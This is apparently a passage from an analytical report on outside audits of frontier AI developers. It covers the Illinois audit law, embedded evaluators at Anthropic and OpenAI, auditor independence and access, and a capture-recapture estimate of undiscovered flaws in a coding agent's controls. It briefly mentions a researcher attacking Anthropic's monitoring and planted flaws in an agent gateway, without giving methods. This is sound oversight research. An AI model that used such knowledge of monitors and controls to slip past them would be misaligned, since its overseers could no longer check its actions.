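Illinois will be the first American state to require annual outside audits of AI developers, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026, and it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The audits begin in 2028. In the version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted ones. The developer can require auditors to read the materials on its premises and can restrict their notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)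 notes that similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

The Illinois auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. That framework concerns catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A rule against publishing company code would rarely matter to such an audit.

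TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, which did not address the lack of standards. In California, AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a state registry where AI auditors would enroll and the public could report misconduct. A registry can identify the auditors, but buyers would still need to know what the auditors had checked.

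Other commitments are voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord in September 2026. It encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let outside evaluators work in their offices with access similar to an employee's.

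| Measure | Who must act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation of the most capable models | Model providers; the Commission may also evaluate | In force |
| EU logging for high-risk systems | Providers and users of those systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Illinois annual audits | Large frontier developers | From January 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Voluntary |
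| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary, under way |

None of these measures requires anyone outside the company to check the coding agent's gateway. Customers who want an outside check have to ask for it in their contracts.

### How the embedded evaluators work

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools in October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that staff may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish.

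OpenAI's arrangements, announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study one large training run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, so much of its work is what the Frontier Model Forum would call supplementation. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the question closest to a claim of enforcement.

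### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor paid by its client may hesitate to report bad news. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

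The Illinois law forbids a financial interest between auditor and developer and any fee that depends on the audit's result. This removes the most direct pressure on the auditor, but the developer still chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for other ways to pay auditors.

Good evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some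 of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment, but it suggests that outside auditing can fail badly when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and that better rules can fix much of the problem.

### Auditors who can't see enough

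Critics say that OpenAI's program falls short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo's team may talk freely only to OpenAI-approved staff, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answers that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) denies that the program is independent. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the article's main complaint, that OpenAI controls much of what assessors may see, matches the published terms.

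Informal conversation can matter as much as documents. An auditor of the coding agent, for example, might learn of the June connection over lunch. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell auditors less.

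Evaluators' right to publish is also unsettled. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports.

Supporters of outside evaluation reply that limited access can still be useful if the auditor may describe the limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe them as essential. If Apollo learns something in conversation that it can't confirm independently, it may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that it declined. Readers can then treat the gap as an unsupported assumption, as they would in a safety case. This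 prevents readers from mistaking a partial audit for a complete one, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence.

### Too few people, too much paper

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his claim. Mother Jones reports that its three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Strict independence rules would further reduce the number of available auditors, because many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares but let other team members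 keep theirs if they disclosed them.

A small team can still find a lot if it chooses its targets well, as the single METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitoring did. This is a good reason to rely on small teams to find a counterexample, but a weaker reason to rely on them to certify that none exists.

Outside review can also become a formality. The defense company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that QinetiQ had supported the case without reading the reports it was supposed to check. An audit that checks only whether a framework exists and somebody signed it risks the same failure. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. That body could plant known flaws in a system, as the coding agent's company did with its gateway, and count how many the auditors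 find.

### How to tell whether outsiders find more

The measurements of Claude Code's auto mode can't settle this question, because the outside researchers chose harder cases than Anthropic did. A fair comparison would give an outside team and a second internal team the same system, access and hours. Without the second internal team, any benefit of adding an outside team might come from the extra work rather than from its independence.

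Suppose the company's first team finds 20 flaws in the coding agent's controls. The outside team finds 15, including three that the first team missed. The second internal team also finds 15, but only one is new. If this pattern held across many systems, it would be good evidence that outsiders notice different flaws than insiders do.

The overlap also affects how many flaws the company thinks remain. If two teams search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, a standard estimate of the total is

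$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers each team finds and $m$ is the number they both find. With the outside team, the estimate is 25 flaws, of which the two teams have found 23. With the second internal team it is about 21.4, of which they have found 21, so the company would conclude that almost nothing remains. The system is the same in both cases. The internal teams overlap more because they look in the same places, and this makes their search seem more complete than it is. Outsiders who rely on the company's own diagrams could share its blind spots too, in which case 25 would also be too low.

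Even if both teams found the same flaws, customers would still need to hear about them. OpenAI knew of the Medicare incident about a month before the people affected did. Researchers could also compare how quickly serious findings reach the people at risk when outsiders are allowed to publish them and when only the company is.
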